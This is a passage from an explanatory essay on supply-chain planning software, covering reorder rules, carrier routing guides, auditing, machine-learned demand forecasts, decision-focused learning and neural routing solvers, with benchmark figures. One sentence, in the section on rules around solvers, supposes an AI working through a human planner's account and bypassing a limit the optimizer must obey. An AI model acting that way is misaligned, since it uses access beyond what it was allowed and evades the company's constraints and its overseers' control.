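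Even a rule this simple depends on what counts as stock. If it ignored goods already on order, it would order more tubs the next day, before the 62 had arrived. Oracle's *How Min-Max Planning Replenishment Quantities Are Calculated* gives an example with a minimum of 100 units and a maximum of 500. The company has 25 units in the building, 50 on order and 90 reserved for customers. A setting controls whether the software subtracts the reservations. Without subtracting them, it counts 75 units as available and suggests ordering 425, but if it subtracts them, it counts −15 and suggests 515.

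The routing guide, a company's ranked list of carriers, is also a rule. When a carrier refuses a load, the software offers it to the next one on the list without looking for a better price. A first backup that charges $1,080 gets the offer even if a carrier that isn't on the list would take the load today for $950. On a quarter of routes, according to the research that Caplice cites, the tenth backup charges at least 62% more than the first carrier.

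Oracle's rule only suggests an order, while transportation software can automatically keep offering a load until a carrier accepts. A very simple program can therefore have more authority to act than the sophisticated heuristic that planned the route.

### Telling heuristics and rules apart

A heuristic searches for a plan that scores well on an objective, while a rule fires when its condition holds, without comparing alternatives. Despite its name, the savings rule is a heuristic because it ranks pairs of customers by distance saved. The nearest-neighbour method is a less clear case because it compares customers before choosing one but never scores a whole plan.

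Some rules contain the result of an earlier comparison. A routing guide stores the results of an optimized auction, and an optimizer can set the numbers in a reorder rule, as at Zalando. These are still rules because nothing repeats the comparison when they run, even though it may be months old. Anyone who can edit the stored list or number can change the resulting decisions without altering the optimizer.

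Penalty weights are harder to classify. The route optimizer described in SAP's *Plan with the VSR Optimizer* minimizes a total cost that includes a penalty for leaving goods undelivered. Suppose a delivery to a remote store would add $600 to the cost of the routes. With a penalty of $500, the cheapest plan leaves the goods behind, and with a penalty of $700, it delivers them. The company's policy on remote customers is then a number in the objective. The optimizer is still comparing plans, so this isn't a rule by the definition above. But with a penalty of $1 million, the optimizer would deliver to the store in practically every case where it could, as it would under an "always deliver" rule.

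SAP's penalty expresses what the company wants, whereas HGS adjusts its overload penalty only to guide the search, and its final plan can't contain an overload. The distinction between heuristics and rules therefore describes how a program works but doesn't show where a company's policies are. Finding them requires reading the weights as well as the rules.

### How rules surround a solver

Companies usually combine a solver or heuristic with rules. SAP's *Conditions and Incompatibilities* describes rules about what may not go together, which apply at several stages of planning. Some apply before routing, when the software groups goods into freight units, each of which it plans as one piece. Others apply during routing. For example, a company can forbid the software to put liquids and solids on the same truck, or to put anything except liquids in tankers. Others apply when the software chooses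 carriers, and can bar a carrier from a particular transport order. Rules can also correct a result after the calculation, as when Oracle's software reduces an order that exceeds a set maximum.

Together, these rules determine which plans the optimizer can consider and which of its results are kept. SAP treats incompatibilities as hard constraints in route optimization, so the optimizer cannot break one to achieve any saving. But when a person breaks the same rule while planning by hand, one of SAP's planning products shows only a warning. An AI working through a human planner's account might therefore bypass a limit that the optimizer must obey.

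Such rules can come from drivers, as some did at UPS. The company's routing system, ORION, uses heuristics to give each of UPS's 55,000 US drivers a route every day (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017). While testing prototypes at 11 sites between 2008 and 2011, UPS challenged experienced drivers to beat the computer. According to Supply & Demand Chain Executive, the contest helped the company find business rules to add to the algorithm. The shortest route isn't always acceptable, because UPS usually delivers to businesses in the morning and to homes in the afternoon, and some air packages have fixed deadlines. Chuck Holland of UPS told Dataversity that ORION uses both hard constraints and soft ones, which a plan may break for a penalty.

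### Auditing

A single rule is easy to audit. If stock was 38, the reorder trigger was 40 and the target was 100, the order should have been 62. For a ranked list of carriers, an auditor can compare the log of offers and refusals with the ranking.

A set of rules gets harder to check as it grows, even if each rule is simple. Suppose a company keeps liquids and solids apart and someone classifies yogurt as a liquid. Yogurt then can't travel with cheese, and the company needs more trucks. Every plan still obeys every rule, so an auditor who only looks for violations will find nothing wrong. One way to find the mistake is to plan the same day again without the rule and compare the costs.

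Heuristics have the opposite problem. Anyone can check that the trucks in a finished plan aren't overloaded and add up the kilometres, but there is often no short explanation of why store 2 is on one truck and not another. The program tried many changes, partly at random, and kept the best plan it found. A second run may produce a different plan.

Heuristics also provide no optimality proof that would expose tampering. If someone altered a heuristic to make every route 3% longer, it would still produce legal plans. Running a second, independent heuristic on the same data would probably reveal the loss, because good heuristics usually come much closer than 3% to the best known plan. But the second program would need all of the company's rules, and, like an optimality proof, it could not detect false data.

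### When conditions change

Rules are brittle because they continue to fire after the reasons for them have gone. A trigger of 40 tubs works as long as the store sells no more than about 40 between ordering and delivery. If a heat wave raises sales in that period to 60, the shelf will be empty before each delivery arrives until someone notices and raises the trigger.

The best evidence on carrier lists is *Dealing with Disruptions*, Caza and Shekhar's MIT study of more than 90 shippers from 2015 to 2021, conducted with the logistics company C.H. Robinson. When trucks were scarce, companies offered loads to more than four backup carriers in turn without success, then turned to the spot market, where transport is sold at the day's price. Those loads moved later and at higher cost. Routes with little traffic were the most likely to run out of willing carriers, while busy routes were disrupted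 mostly in years of scarcity or in extreme events such as Hurricane Harvey. The study compared disrupted weeks with a six-month benchmark from the same year, so it can't fully separate the effect of the lists from that of the shortage, which would have raised prices under any buying method.

Heuristics adapt better, as long as the change appears in their data. Given the new travel times, a heuristic can plan around a closed bridge the same morning, whereas a fixed list of routes would still send trucks across it. But it can't respond to a closure that nobody has entered, and it keeps minimizing the same objective even if the company's priorities have changed.

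Making a system less brittle can also make it harder to audit. Caplice recommends live quotes, which would replace a stale ranking of carriers with a current comparison. An auditor can check a fixed ranking months later, but checking a choice among live quotes requires a record of every quote at that moment, including those from carriers that were not chosen.

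## Machine-learned forecasts and how they steer the plan

Solvers, heuristics and rule engines need figures about the future, such as how much yogurt a store will sell or how long a road will take to drive. Forecasting models supply many of them. *Artificial Intelligence in Supply Chain Optimization* (Galande, Mohammadi Jozani and Büyüktahtakın, 2025) reviews 199 articles that combine machine learning with optimization in physical supply chains, and finds that machine learning mainly either estimates the inputs to a plan or generates the plan itself.

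### Demand, travel time and lead time

Companies want to forecast demand, but they record sales. If customers want 100 tubs and the shelf holds 80, the company records 80 sales. In experiments with retail data, *Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control* (2025) found that a forecast trained on such records systematically underestimated demand. A forecast that is too low makes the next stockout more likely, as do the store employees' cuts after a stockout.

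A routing program needs a travel time for every leg it considers. It can estimate this by dividing the length of each road segment by its predicted speed and adding up the results. *Low-Rank Cyclostationarity Predictive Routing Is Almost as Good as Real-Time Data-based Routing* (2026) tests forecasts for about 5,000 road segments in Seoul. Routes planned from the forecasts were nearly as fast as routes planned from live traffic data, though the paper warns that a low average delay can hide a few very long delays.

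Lead time is the wait between placing an order and receiving the goods. It matters even when the supplier is always on time, because stock has to last until the next delivery and forecast errors add up until then. Suppose weekly errors have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 20 units. Over four weeks, the total error has a standard deviation of 40 if the weekly errors are independent, but 80 if they all have the same size and direction. *Beyond recency and magnitude* (2026) notes that the conventional calculation assumes independence, so it can be wrong.

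### Why a range beats a single number

Suppose a motorway always takes 60 minutes, while a shortcut takes 45 minutes on four days out of five and 110 on the fifth. The shortcut is faster on average, at 58 minutes. But if the store's loading dock closes 75 minutes after a truck sets off, a truck on the shortcut misses it one day in five. *Joint upper-bound coverage and route-choice utility* (2026) likewise notes that the route with the lowest expected time need not be the least risky. A planner can't see this risk in a forecast that gives only averages.

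Many forecasting models therefore predict quantiles. The 0.75 quantile of demand is the number that demand has a 75% chance of staying at or below. To train a model to predict the quantile $q$, developers usually minimize the pinball loss, which for a forecast $f$ and actual demand $y$ is

$$\ell_q(y,f)=\max\big(q\,(y-f),\;(1-q)\,(f-y)\big)$$

For the 0.75 quantile, the penalty is 0.75 for each unit of underestimate and 0.25 for each unit of overestimate. Raising the forecast by one unit therefore lowers the penalty by 0.75 whenever demand turns out higher and raises it by 0.25 whenever demand turns out lower. These effects balance when demand exceeds the forecast a quarter of the time, which is the definition of the 0.75 quantile.

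Researchers score quantile forecasts with the same loss on data the model has not seen. They also check coverage: the range from the 0.1 to the 0.9 quantile should contain about 80% of the actual values. The pinball loss penalizes overly wide ranges, which coverage alone would reward.

Forecasters can turn a single-number prediction into a range by using the model's past errors. *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* (Iyer and Dabbeeru, 2026) did this on nine data sets from four retailers. For single items in single stores, ranges meant to contain 80% of actual sales contained 79% on average. For whole stores they contained only 65% to 68%, so a manager who used them to plan staffing would see sales fall outside the range more often than the expected 20% of the time.

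### Gradient-boosted trees

The standard machine-learning method for forecasting retail demand is gradient-boosted trees. Zalando chose LightGBM, which is one version of it. The program starts with a crude prediction, say 100 tubs every day. It then builds a small decision tree that splits the days into groups to explain the errors. The tree might separate promotion days, when sales were 60 above the prediction, from other days, when they were 10 below. The program adds a fraction of that correction, perhaps a tenth, so the predictions become 106 and 99. It fits the next tree to the remaining errors, and this tree may split the days by weekday or price. Iyer and Dabbeeru's LightGBM models ran for 500 to 1,000 such rounds, using past sales, the calendar, and planned prices and promotions.

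Tree-based models became known for accurate forecasts through M5, a forecasting competition on Walmart's daily sales from 2011 to 2016, in which the leading entries relied on the tree-based program LightGBM. More recent tests on store data have had broadly similar results. *Comparative Analysis of Modern Machine Learning Models for Retail Sales Forecasting* (2025) found that LightGBM and a similar program, XGBoost, beat deep neural networks in most of its scenarios.

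They are less accurate for unfamiliar products. When Iyer and Dabbeeru left a fifth of the items out of training, LightGBM's forecasts for those items came to only 66% to 93% of actual sales, depending on the data set. Most of the loss in accuracy came from using the item label as an input, because the label of an item left out of training told the model nothing useful. Without the label, the forecasts rose to between 85% and 105% of sales, but LightGBM became less accurate on the items it had been trained on.

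### Time-series foundation models

A time-series foundation model learns from a large and varied collection of past series, such as electricity use, sales and traffic, and can then forecast a new series without further training (zero-shot forecasting). It is to LightGBM what a general language model is to a program built for one task, but it still only forecasts.

Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos-2*, describe Amazon's model, which has 120 million parameters (a small fraction of the size of a large language model). It works as follows:

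1. It rescales each series, so that a shop selling 5 tubs and one selling 5,000 look alike, and cuts it into short patches.
2. It alternates between two kinds of attention, a calculation that weighs which pieces of information matter for which others. One compares different times within a series. The other compares related series at the same time, such as yogurt sales and the promotion calendar.
3. It outputs quantiles for all the future periods together, including the extreme 0.01 and 0.99 quantiles.

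Much of Chronos-2's training data consists of synthetic series that its developers linked at random, some instantly and some with a delay, so that the model would learn to look for such links. They compared models on fev-bench, a set of 100 forecasting tasks from retail, energy, health care and other fields, by measuring how much each improved on repeating the last season's values. Chronos-2's improvement was 11.8 percentage points larger than that of CatBoost, the best tree-based model. Chronos-2 was also about 50 times faster, counting the time to train and tune CatBoost.

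The retail results in Iyer and Dabbeeru are less favourable to foundation models. They compared tuned LightGBM with Google's TimesFM and with Chronos-Bolt, an older relative of Chronos-2, neither of which was trained on the retailers' data. They also tuned their own neural network, which they call a world model. It keeps a running summary of each item and updates it each period using the planned prices and promotions. The table gives their results for four of the nine data sets. An error of 1 means the forecast typically misses by as much as sales typically change from one period to the next.

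| Data set | LightGBM | Average of LightGBM and world model | TimesFM, given planned promotions | Chronos-Bolt | Repeat last season |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart (M5) | 0.697 | 0.658 | 0.982 | 1.184 | 1.146 |
| Favorita, a grocer in Ecuador | 0.448 | 0.403 | 0.501 | 0.595 | 0.662 |
| Breakfast foods in 77 US stores | 0.494 | 0.469 | 0.482 | 0.722 | 1.038 |
| Cheese at Dominick's, Chicago | 0.532 | 0.477 | 0.612 | 0.765 | 1.187 |

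LightGBM beat TimesFM on eight of the nine data sets, and averaging LightGBM with the world model usually did even better. But the tuning took over 1,000 runs and 4,305 hours of computing, whereas a foundation model is ready to use immediately. The test also left out Chronos-2, so it doesn't show whether the best foundation models would beat carefully tuned trees on grocery sales. Companies can also train a foundation model further on their own kind of data, which *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (Laglil, Pracca and colleagues, 2026) found consistently improved on zero-shot accuracy.

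Part of the difference between models comes from whether they use information about promotions and holidays. *t0* (2026), a report on another foundation model, points out that most such models use only the past values of one series. Giving a model planned prices and promotions doesn't always help. When Iyer and Dabbeeru gave them to Timestral, which Mistral released in October 2026, its forecasts for a full year came to between 1.4 and 18.7 times actual sales. A company that based its orders on these forecasts, with no limit on order size, could have bought several years' supply of crackers.

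Public benchmarks may also overstate the accuracy of foundation models, since the models' training data may have included the test series. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas, 2026) therefore included recently collected data. On electricity use in Poland, Chronos-2 and two other foundation models were off by about 4% over 12 hours, compared with 14% for ARIMA, a classical statistical method. This suggests the advantage over older statistical methods is real, but the comparison did not include boosted trees.

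Their ranges are more worrying. On vehicle counts at a Romanian road junction, TimesFM was among the most accurate models ten seconds ahead, with nearly perfect coverage. Half an hour ahead, its coverage was off by 73 percentage points, so its 80% range contained only around a tenth of the counts or fewer. Chronos-2's coverage stayed within 6 points of the target. The recording lasted about two hours and allowed only two half-hour tests, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, a planner who relied on TimesFM's range here would have been far too confident.

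### From a forecast to an order

Suppose a missed sale costs a store $6 and an unsold unit costs it $2. By the newsvendor formula, the store should cover demand with probability

$$\frac{6}{6+2}=0.75$$

If demand follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the 0.75 quantile lies 0.674 standard deviations above the mean:

$$Q=100+0.674\times 20\approx 113$$

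The store orders 113 units. The 13 units above expected demand are its safety stock. If the forecast mean rises by 20 and nothing else changes, the order rises to about 133.

The order also depends on the width of the forecast. With a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 40, the order is 127. A change in the stated uncertainty can therefore add 14 units to the order, and a manager who looks only at expected sales would not notice. When a product is so expensive to waste that the target probability is below 50%, a wider forecast leads to a smaller order.

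Companies can gain a good deal by handling forecast uncertainty better. In a simulation with 153 products, *Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and heavy-tailed forecast errors* (2026) replaced a company's safety-stock method with one that allows for forecast errors that cluster and are sometimes extreme. Average inventory fell by 9.9%, and the average stockout shortened from 2.34 to 1.83 days.

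### Why accuracy and decision quality differ

Forecast errors of the same size count equally in a standard accuracy score, but they can cost different amounts. If true demand has a mean of 100, the store in the example can expect to lose about $51 per period to shortages and surpluses even with the right forecast. The expected loss rises to about $70 if the forecast is 20 too high and to about $80 if it is 20 too low. The low forecast loses more because missed sales cost more than leftovers.

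Choices between alternatives make the difference starker. Say one road takes 50 minutes and another takes 52.

| Forecast for the 50-minute road | Forecast for the 52-minute road | Errors (minutes) | Road chosen | Time lost (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 51 | 3 and 1 | 52-minute road | 2 |
| 70 | 80 | 20 and 28 | 50-minute road | 0 |

The forecast with small errors leads to the wrong road and the one with large errors leads to the right road, because the choice depends only on which road is predicted to be faster. Researchers call the time lost "regret", meaning how much worse a decision turns out than the best one available in hindsight. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) adds a third road that is clearly worse than the others. Forecasting its travel time precisely is wasted effort, as long as the forecast still ranks it last.

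A more accurate forecast can also lead to worse stock decisions. In *Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs*, Fukuhara, Alabdallah and colleagues (2026) simulated 48 scenarios of demand for truck spare parts, which customers need only occasionally. XGBoost, a tree-based method, had an average error of 0.43 units, against 0.52 for Croston's method, a simple technique that separately forecasts how often orders come and how large they are. Yet XGBoost's total cost was 11% higher. Random forest, another tree-based method, had the same error as XGBoost, but its total cost was almost as low as that of Croston's method. The simulation gave every part the same price and lead time, and its stock policy assumed normally distributed demand, which is a poor fit for such parts. The ranking might change under a better policy, which would also show that a forecast's value depends on the policy that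 uses it.

More accurate forecasts still tend to lower costs. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fed forecasts for a group of Walmart foods into a newsvendor simulation and found that machine-learned models, especially deep networks, consistently lowered inventory costs compared with classical ones. In a similar simulation by Iyer and Dabbeeru, the averaged forecast led to lower ordering costs than LightGBM on six of nine data sets, by at most 4%. For cheese, the averaged forecast was slightly more accurate than LightGBM for single items in single stores, but its orders cost 0.6% more.

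### Decision-focused learning

Decision-focused learning trains a forecasting model on the cost of the decisions it leads to. For each past day, the program makes a forecast, runs the optimizer on it, and calculates what the resulting decision would have cost under that day's actual conditions. It then adjusts the model to lower that cost.

The adjustment is difficult because regret changes in jumps. In the two-road example, lowering the first forecast from 53 to 52 minutes doesn't change the road, so the regret stays at 2 and the program gets no sign that it is moving in the right direction. Developers therefore train on a smoother substitute. A common one, SPO+, reduces in this example to

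$$\max\big(0,\;2+2(f_1-f_2)\big)$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the forecasts for the 50-minute and 52-minute roads. The forecast of 53 and 51 scores 6, and 52 and 51 scores 4, so the program can see progress. The forecast of 70 and 80 scores 0, and training leaves it alone.

In the order-quantity example, the cost is exactly eight times the pinball loss for the 0.75 quantile, so a company that trains a forecast of that quantile is already training on the cost of the order, without any such trick.

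*Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning for Linear Optimization Problems* (2025) reports that SPO+ cut average regret on a shortest-path problem from 0.144 with ordinary training to 0.052. On a problem of choosing items under several capacity limits, SPO+ cut it only from 0.103 to 0.082, and another decision-focused method did worse than ordinary training, at 0.159. Training with SPO+ takes longer because it requires solving the optimization problem repeatedly. The paper's own method avoids this repeated solving and came close to SPO+ on the second problem in about a thirtieth of the time.

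*Decision Aware Origin-Destination Demand Estimation with Structurally Constrained Data* (2026) tests two decision-focused ways to estimate how much traffic flows between each pair of places. One cut average regret by 65% and the other by 79%, and both beat the ordinary approach in all 15 settings. The better one took 21 times as long to solve as the other.

How much decision-focused learning helps depends largely on how well an ordinary model can fit the data. In *Decision-Focused Learning*, Liu (2026) gives the example of a driver choosing between a road with a fixed cost and one whose cost depends on a measure of weather and travel conditions. The driver should switch roads when that measure is around 1. The straight line that best fits the cost data puts the switch at 4, while a line that fits worse overall puts it in the right place. A curve of the right shape would both fit the data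 and get the decision right. Liu explains that when a model can represent the true relationship, ordinary training generally learns it faster, because regret discards information about the size of each error. *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize* (2026) also concludes, from earlier theory, that decision-focused methods are mainly useful when the model has the wrong form.

Real demand rarely follows a simple formula, which favours the decision-focused approach. Flexible models such as boosted trees reduce this advantage because they can fit many demand patterns. A retailer may also use one forecast for orders, staffing and supplier contracts, and a forecast trained for one of these decisions may be misleading for the others. Some companies go further and train policies that choose the order quantity directly.

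### Influence without execution authority

A forecasting model can't place an order or send out a truck. But if an error or tampering raises its forecast by 20 units, a store can receive 20 more units without anyone changing the optimizer or its permissions.

If a product ships only in whole cases, many small changes in its forecast don't affect the order, but a small increase near a threshold can add a whole case.

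The rest of the system limits how far a forecast can move the plan. A higher forecast can't put more goods on a truck than the load constraint allows, or send them to an address that isn't in the optimization problem. An order cap in the rule engine keeps a forecast of 18 times normal sales from becoming an order of that size, and a person who confirms orders may catch a smaller error. Neither the cap nor the person would reliably catch a forecast that is always slightly high.

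Comparing forecasts with actual sales eventually reveals a bias, but a smaller bias takes longer to detect. Suppose demand varies independently from day to day with a standard deviation of 20 units. A forecast that is 20 units too high stands out clearly after about nine days, because the average error over nine days has a standard deviation of only about 7 units. A forecast that is 5 units too high takes about 144 days to stand out as clearly.

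Forecasts that are too low are harder to detect because sales records leave out demand that the store couldn't meet. If the store in the example forecasts 80 when true mean demand is 100, it orders 93 units and sells out on most days. Its recorded sales average about 88, so the forecast seems to be 8 too low when it is 20 too low. Recording when the shelf ran empty would help to reveal the remaining 12.

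Comparing forecasts with sales also works less well for decision-focused models, because their forecasts may be far off while their decisions are good. An auditor would have to recompute the decisions and their costs. The Chinese retailer JD.com uses a model that is easier to audit. According to *JD.com Improves Fulfillment Efficiency with Data-driven Integrated Assortment Planning and Inventory Allocation* (2025), the model produces explicit sales forecasts and uses them to set safety stock and target inventory, so analysts can check whether a bad stock target came from a bad forecast.

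## Learned models that produce the plan themselves

A learned policy takes in data on customers and trucks, or on sales and stock levels, and returns the decision itself, such as a route or an order quantity. Most of the research is on routing, for which Ba and colleagues count 344 methods, but the strongest evidence of real use comes from inventory.

### Building a route stop by stop

A neural routing solver is a learned policy for routing. Most of them resemble the nearest-neighbour method in that they add one stop at a time to the end of a route, but a trained network chooses the stop:

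1. An encoder reads the whole problem once and turns each customer into a list of numbers. It uses attention, so the numbers for one store also reflect where the other stores are.
2. A decoder combines these numbers with the state of the current route, such as the truck's position and remaining room, and gives each unvisited customer a score.
3. The program rules out customers whose goods no longer fit, which researchers call masking, and turns the other scores into probabilities.
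4. It picks a stop, updates the truck's load, and returns to step 2 until every customer has a place.

A customer with score $u_i$ gets the probability

$$p_i=\frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

where the sum covers the customers still allowed. If three stores score 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. If the first store's goods don't fit, the other two get 73% and 27%. During training the program draws stops at random with these probabilities, and in use it often just takes the likeliest one.

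A poor early choice stays in the route, as it does with nearest neighbour. POMO, a solver from 2020 that many later ones build on, reduces this problem by building a plan from each possible first stop and keeping the shortest. Other models score every possible leg in one pass, and a search procedure then assembles the route. That is faster, but the scores don't change as the trucks fill up.

### Repairing an existing plan

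Some learned solvers start from a complete plan and improve it. The more successful ones use a version of ruin-and-recreate, in which a hand-written rule usually removes some stops and the network decides how to put them back. LEHD can remove a random stretch of a route and rebuild it stop by stop. DRHG treats each remaining piece of route as a single point, so the network only has to connect those points and the loose stops. The repair can stay the same size even if the problem has 10,000 customers.

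### Copying a solver or learning by trial and error

A network can learn routing by copying a strong solver. The solver produces routes for many practice problems, and the network learns to predict the next stop in each route. This uses the examples efficiently, but the network is unlikely to become better than the solver.

In reinforcement learning, the network builds its own routes and the only feedback is their length. In the four-store example from the section on heuristics, suppose the network produces one plan of 56 km and one of 64 km, for an average of 60 km. For each plan $\tau$ with length $L(\tau)$, training changes the network's parameters in proportion to

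$$\big(\bar{L}-L(\tau)\big)\,\nabla\log p(\tau)$$

where $\bar{L}$ is the average length and $\nabla\log p(\tau)$ is the direction that makes the plan more likely. The 56 km plan is 4 km better than average, so all the choices that led to it become more likely. The choices behind the 64 km plan become less likely.

This method needs no solved examples and could in principle find better routes than any existing solver. But each attempt produces only one score for dozens of choices, so training takes an enormous number of attempts. In *MixRoute* (2026), Yi, Huang and colleagues trained their solver on 65 million random problems with 100 stops each. Developers also combine the two methods. In *Constraints Matrix Diffusion based Generative Neural Solver for Vehicle Routing Problems* (2026), one part of the solver first learns from the plans that hybrid genetic search (HGS) found for 50,000 synthetic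 problems. Reinforcement learning then trains the part that builds the routes.

### A test on public problems

The most informative comparison is the benchmark by Ba and colleagues, who ran learned solvers and heuristics on 110 public problems with load limits (CVRP) and 228 travelling salesman problems, some with close to 100,000 stops. Each learned solver had to use one pretrained model for all sizes. The researchers switched off most extras, such as following several partial routes at once or tuning the model on the test problem, although repair solvers could run for up to 1,000 rounds. A solver failed a problem if it ran out of memory, took over ten hours, or returned a plan more than twice as long as the best known one. HGS and AILS-II, another strong heuristic, got a third of a second per customer.

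| Method for CVRP | Average gap | Problems solved | Gap below 1,000 customers | Time below 1,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-II (heuristic) | 0.68% | 110 | 0.57% | 134 s |
| HGS (heuristic) | 0.85% | 110 | 0.29% | 111 s |
| GFACS (learned, with local search) | 2.80% | 103 | 2.60% | 406 s |
| LEHD (learned, 1,000 repairs) | 4.32% | 106 | 3.58% | 796 s |
| ReLD (learned, stop by stop) | 4.58% | 107 | 4.10% | 0.4 s |
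| L2R (learned, stop by stop) | 8.48% | 110 | 8.16% | 2.5 s |
| Nearest neighbour (simple heuristic) | 20.39% | 110 | 21.17% | 0.03 s |

The learned solvers clearly beat nearest neighbour here, so the networks have learned something useful about routing, but they are well behind the good heuristics. For a fleet that drives a million kilometres a year, the difference between ReLD and HGS on the smaller problems would be nearly 40,000 km.

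GFACS has the lowest average gap of the learned solvers, but much of that result comes from classical local search. When the researchers switched off local search in the final round and took the best plan from that round, the gap rose to 36.75%.

On the six largest problems, L2R had a gap of 11.1% from the best known plans, hardly better than nearest neighbour's 11.8%. HGS also did poorly at that size, with a gap of 7.9%, slightly worse than the 7.4% of SIL, a learned repair method. A paper that used HGS as its only baseline could therefore have reported a win for machine learning, even though AILS-II had a gap of only 1.6%.

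The travelling salesman results were similar. LKH-3, a leading heuristic, had an average gap of 0.03%, compared with 1.71% for DRHG, the best of the learned solvers that solved all 228 problems. On problems with fewer than 1,000 stops, DRHG came within 0.10%, but it took about 770 seconds per problem, compared with 8 seconds for LKH-3.

### Why earlier tests looked better

Ba and colleagues also ran the usual test, on travelling salesman problems with stops placed uniformly at random in a square. When it built routes stop by stop, LEHD had a gap of 0.6% with 100 stops and 3.1% with 1,000. On public problems, using the same procedure, its gap was 4.9% with fewer than 1,000 stops and 20.1% with 1,000 to 10,000.

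The most likely explanation is that the networks learned strategies that suit the generator of their training problems. Most developers train and test on evenly scattered stops, whereas real customers cluster in towns. Many papers also used a separate model for each problem size, or compared their solver with a heuristic that was poorly tuned or had too little time to run.

MixRoute is meant to fix the first of these problems by changing how the network rescales numbers between its layers, so that an unfamiliar map or truck size disturbs it less. On synthetic problems with load limits, its routes averaged 0.72% longer than LKH-3's. On problems like those in its training they were 1.03% shorter, which is possible because Yi and colleagues gave LKH-3 a short run. On seven sets of public problems, its routes were 7.94% longer than the best known plans. That improves on POMO's 11.80%, but a learned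 solver from November 2026 can still be mediocre on public benchmarks despite excellent results on synthetic data.

In the same experiments, POMO's routes were 0.9% shorter than LKH-3's on problems like those it was trained on, but 8.3% longer on average when the trucks' capacity changed. A company that made a routine change, such as buying larger trucks, might get worse routes until it retrained the model.

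Better test data has been available for some time. Queiroga and colleagues describe a set of 10,000 varied problems, each with 100 customers and a known optimal solution, and a program for generating similar training problems. Machine-learning researchers have not used it much, probably out of inertia. Roads are another difficulty, because one-way streets can make the distance between two places depend on the direction of travel. Most neural solvers assume straight-line distances that are the same in both directions, as Yi, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *RADAR*.

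### What the speed is worth

ReLD needed under half a second on problems where HGS took about 111 seconds on average to reach its best plan. This overstates ReLD's advantage, because HGS has worse plans ready much earlier. The benchmark doesn't show how good HGS's plan is after half a second. The times are also hard to compare because ReLD ran on a graphics chip.

A supermarket that plans its routes overnight gains little from planning them two minutes faster. Speed matters more when orders arrive while trucks are on the road. According to CVRPLib, the public library of routing problems, methods based on machine learning perform best in some variants with uncertain or changing information. Speed also matters when a planner compares many options. If a driver can make only 99 of 100 deliveries, finding the best one to drop means planning 100 routes by brute force. Narad, Boussioux and Wagner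 (2026), in *Beyond Solving*, trained a small model to rank such options using the internal numbers of a neural routing solver. A planner can then run a full solver on only the top five. On real road networks, this approach beat simple repair rules on several measures.

The benchmark may also be too strict, since a company could add the extra search that it forbids. Search helps, but it uses up the time saved. With 1,000 repairs, LEHD's average gap on the CVRP problems fell from 12.0% to 4.3%, but this took seven times as long as HGS on the smaller problems. Tuning the model on a company's own routes seems more promising to me than extra search, because a chain that serves the same stores from the same depot every day only needs a model that works on its own map.

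 Ba and colleagues likewise see such tuning as a practical route to deployment, though they did not test it.

Classical search still dominates the best results. In November 2026, CVRPLib (2026) listed new record plans from ruin-and-recreate and other combinations of heuristics. Language models have begun to write parts of the search. *A Three-Tier Cooperative Search Framework with LLM-Evolved Components* (An, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such search, which set about half of the final records in the contest on very large problems.

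### Hard constraints

Masking handles load limits well, because goods that don't fit on one truck can go on another. Delivery windows are harder when one vehicle has to serve everyone. Suppose it is 8:00. Store A is 20 minutes away and accepts goods until noon. Store B is 30 minutes away and accepts them until 8:40, and the drive from A to B takes 30 minutes. A mask that checks only the next stop would allow A, since the truck arrives there at 8:20, but the truck would then reach B ten minutes late. To rule out A, the program would have to check whether any order of the remaining stops still works, and that check is itself NP-hard.

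*Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems* (Bi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares solvers on 10,000 synthetic problems of this kind, each with 100 stops. POMO found no legal route for any of them. LKH-3 failed on 31% in a short run and on 0.13% in a long run that took 1.4 days. The researchers' own solver, CaR, builds complete routes that may break some time windows, then repairs them in up to 20 steps. Training penalizes it for every late arrival. Its best version failed on 0.02% of the problems and took 2.4 minutes for all 10,000. Its routes were about 0.15% longer than those from LKH-3's long run.

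CaR also did well on problems that combine load limits, pickups, delivery windows and a maximum route length. It solved 1,000 such problems with 100 customers each in 19 seconds. Its routes were 2.4% shorter than those that OR-Tools, a widely used optimization toolkit, found in 3.5 hours. This is probably the best argument for neural routing solvers, because companies have many constraints and classical heuristics are weaker on such problems. But the test problems came from the same kind of generator as the training problems, which made earlier solvers look better than they were.

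Companies also have rules that no researcher anticipated. Most neural solvers handle one type of problem, and those that handle several mostly cover new combinations of rules their developers had already included. Walmart's engineers can add a rule to the checks that every candidate route must pass, whereas a learned solver may need new inputs and retraining. A company can check the learned solver's finished route and use a heuristic instead if the route breaks a rule, but then the company has to maintain both programs.

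### Learned inventory policies

A new routing method competes with heuristics that already come within 1% of the best known plans. Inventory management leaves more room for improvement, because demand is uncertain and the textbook formulas rest on assumptions that don't hold for real products. A company can also replay past demand to see how any ordering policy would have performed.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that, in early results, deep reinforcement learning matched strong heuristics on some classic inventory problems only after extensive tuning, and that specialized policies often beat it.

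Alibaba has since begun using reinforcement learning to restock everything it sells itself on Tmall, its online marketplace. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Alibaba, report in *DeepStock* that by October 2025 one policy covered more than 100,000 products in about 20 warehouses, or over a million combinations of product and warehouse. The policy uses 190 facts about each product, including its supplier, lead time and upcoming promotions. Training rewards it for avoiding days that end in a stockout and for keeping goods in the warehouse only briefly. In one set of tests, lowering the stockout rate by one percentage point counted as much as moving stock two days faster.

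The main obstacle was tuning. Reinforcement learning has many settings, such as how much to change the network at each step, and a poor choice can ruin the result. One training run at Alibaba took about 24 hours. The team's solution was to build an old inventory rule into the policy. Instead of an order quantity, the network outputs five weights, and a formula turns them into an order:

$$\text{order}=\max\big(0,\;w_1f_1+w_2f_2+w_3f_3+w_4f_4+w_5-\text{stock}\big)$$

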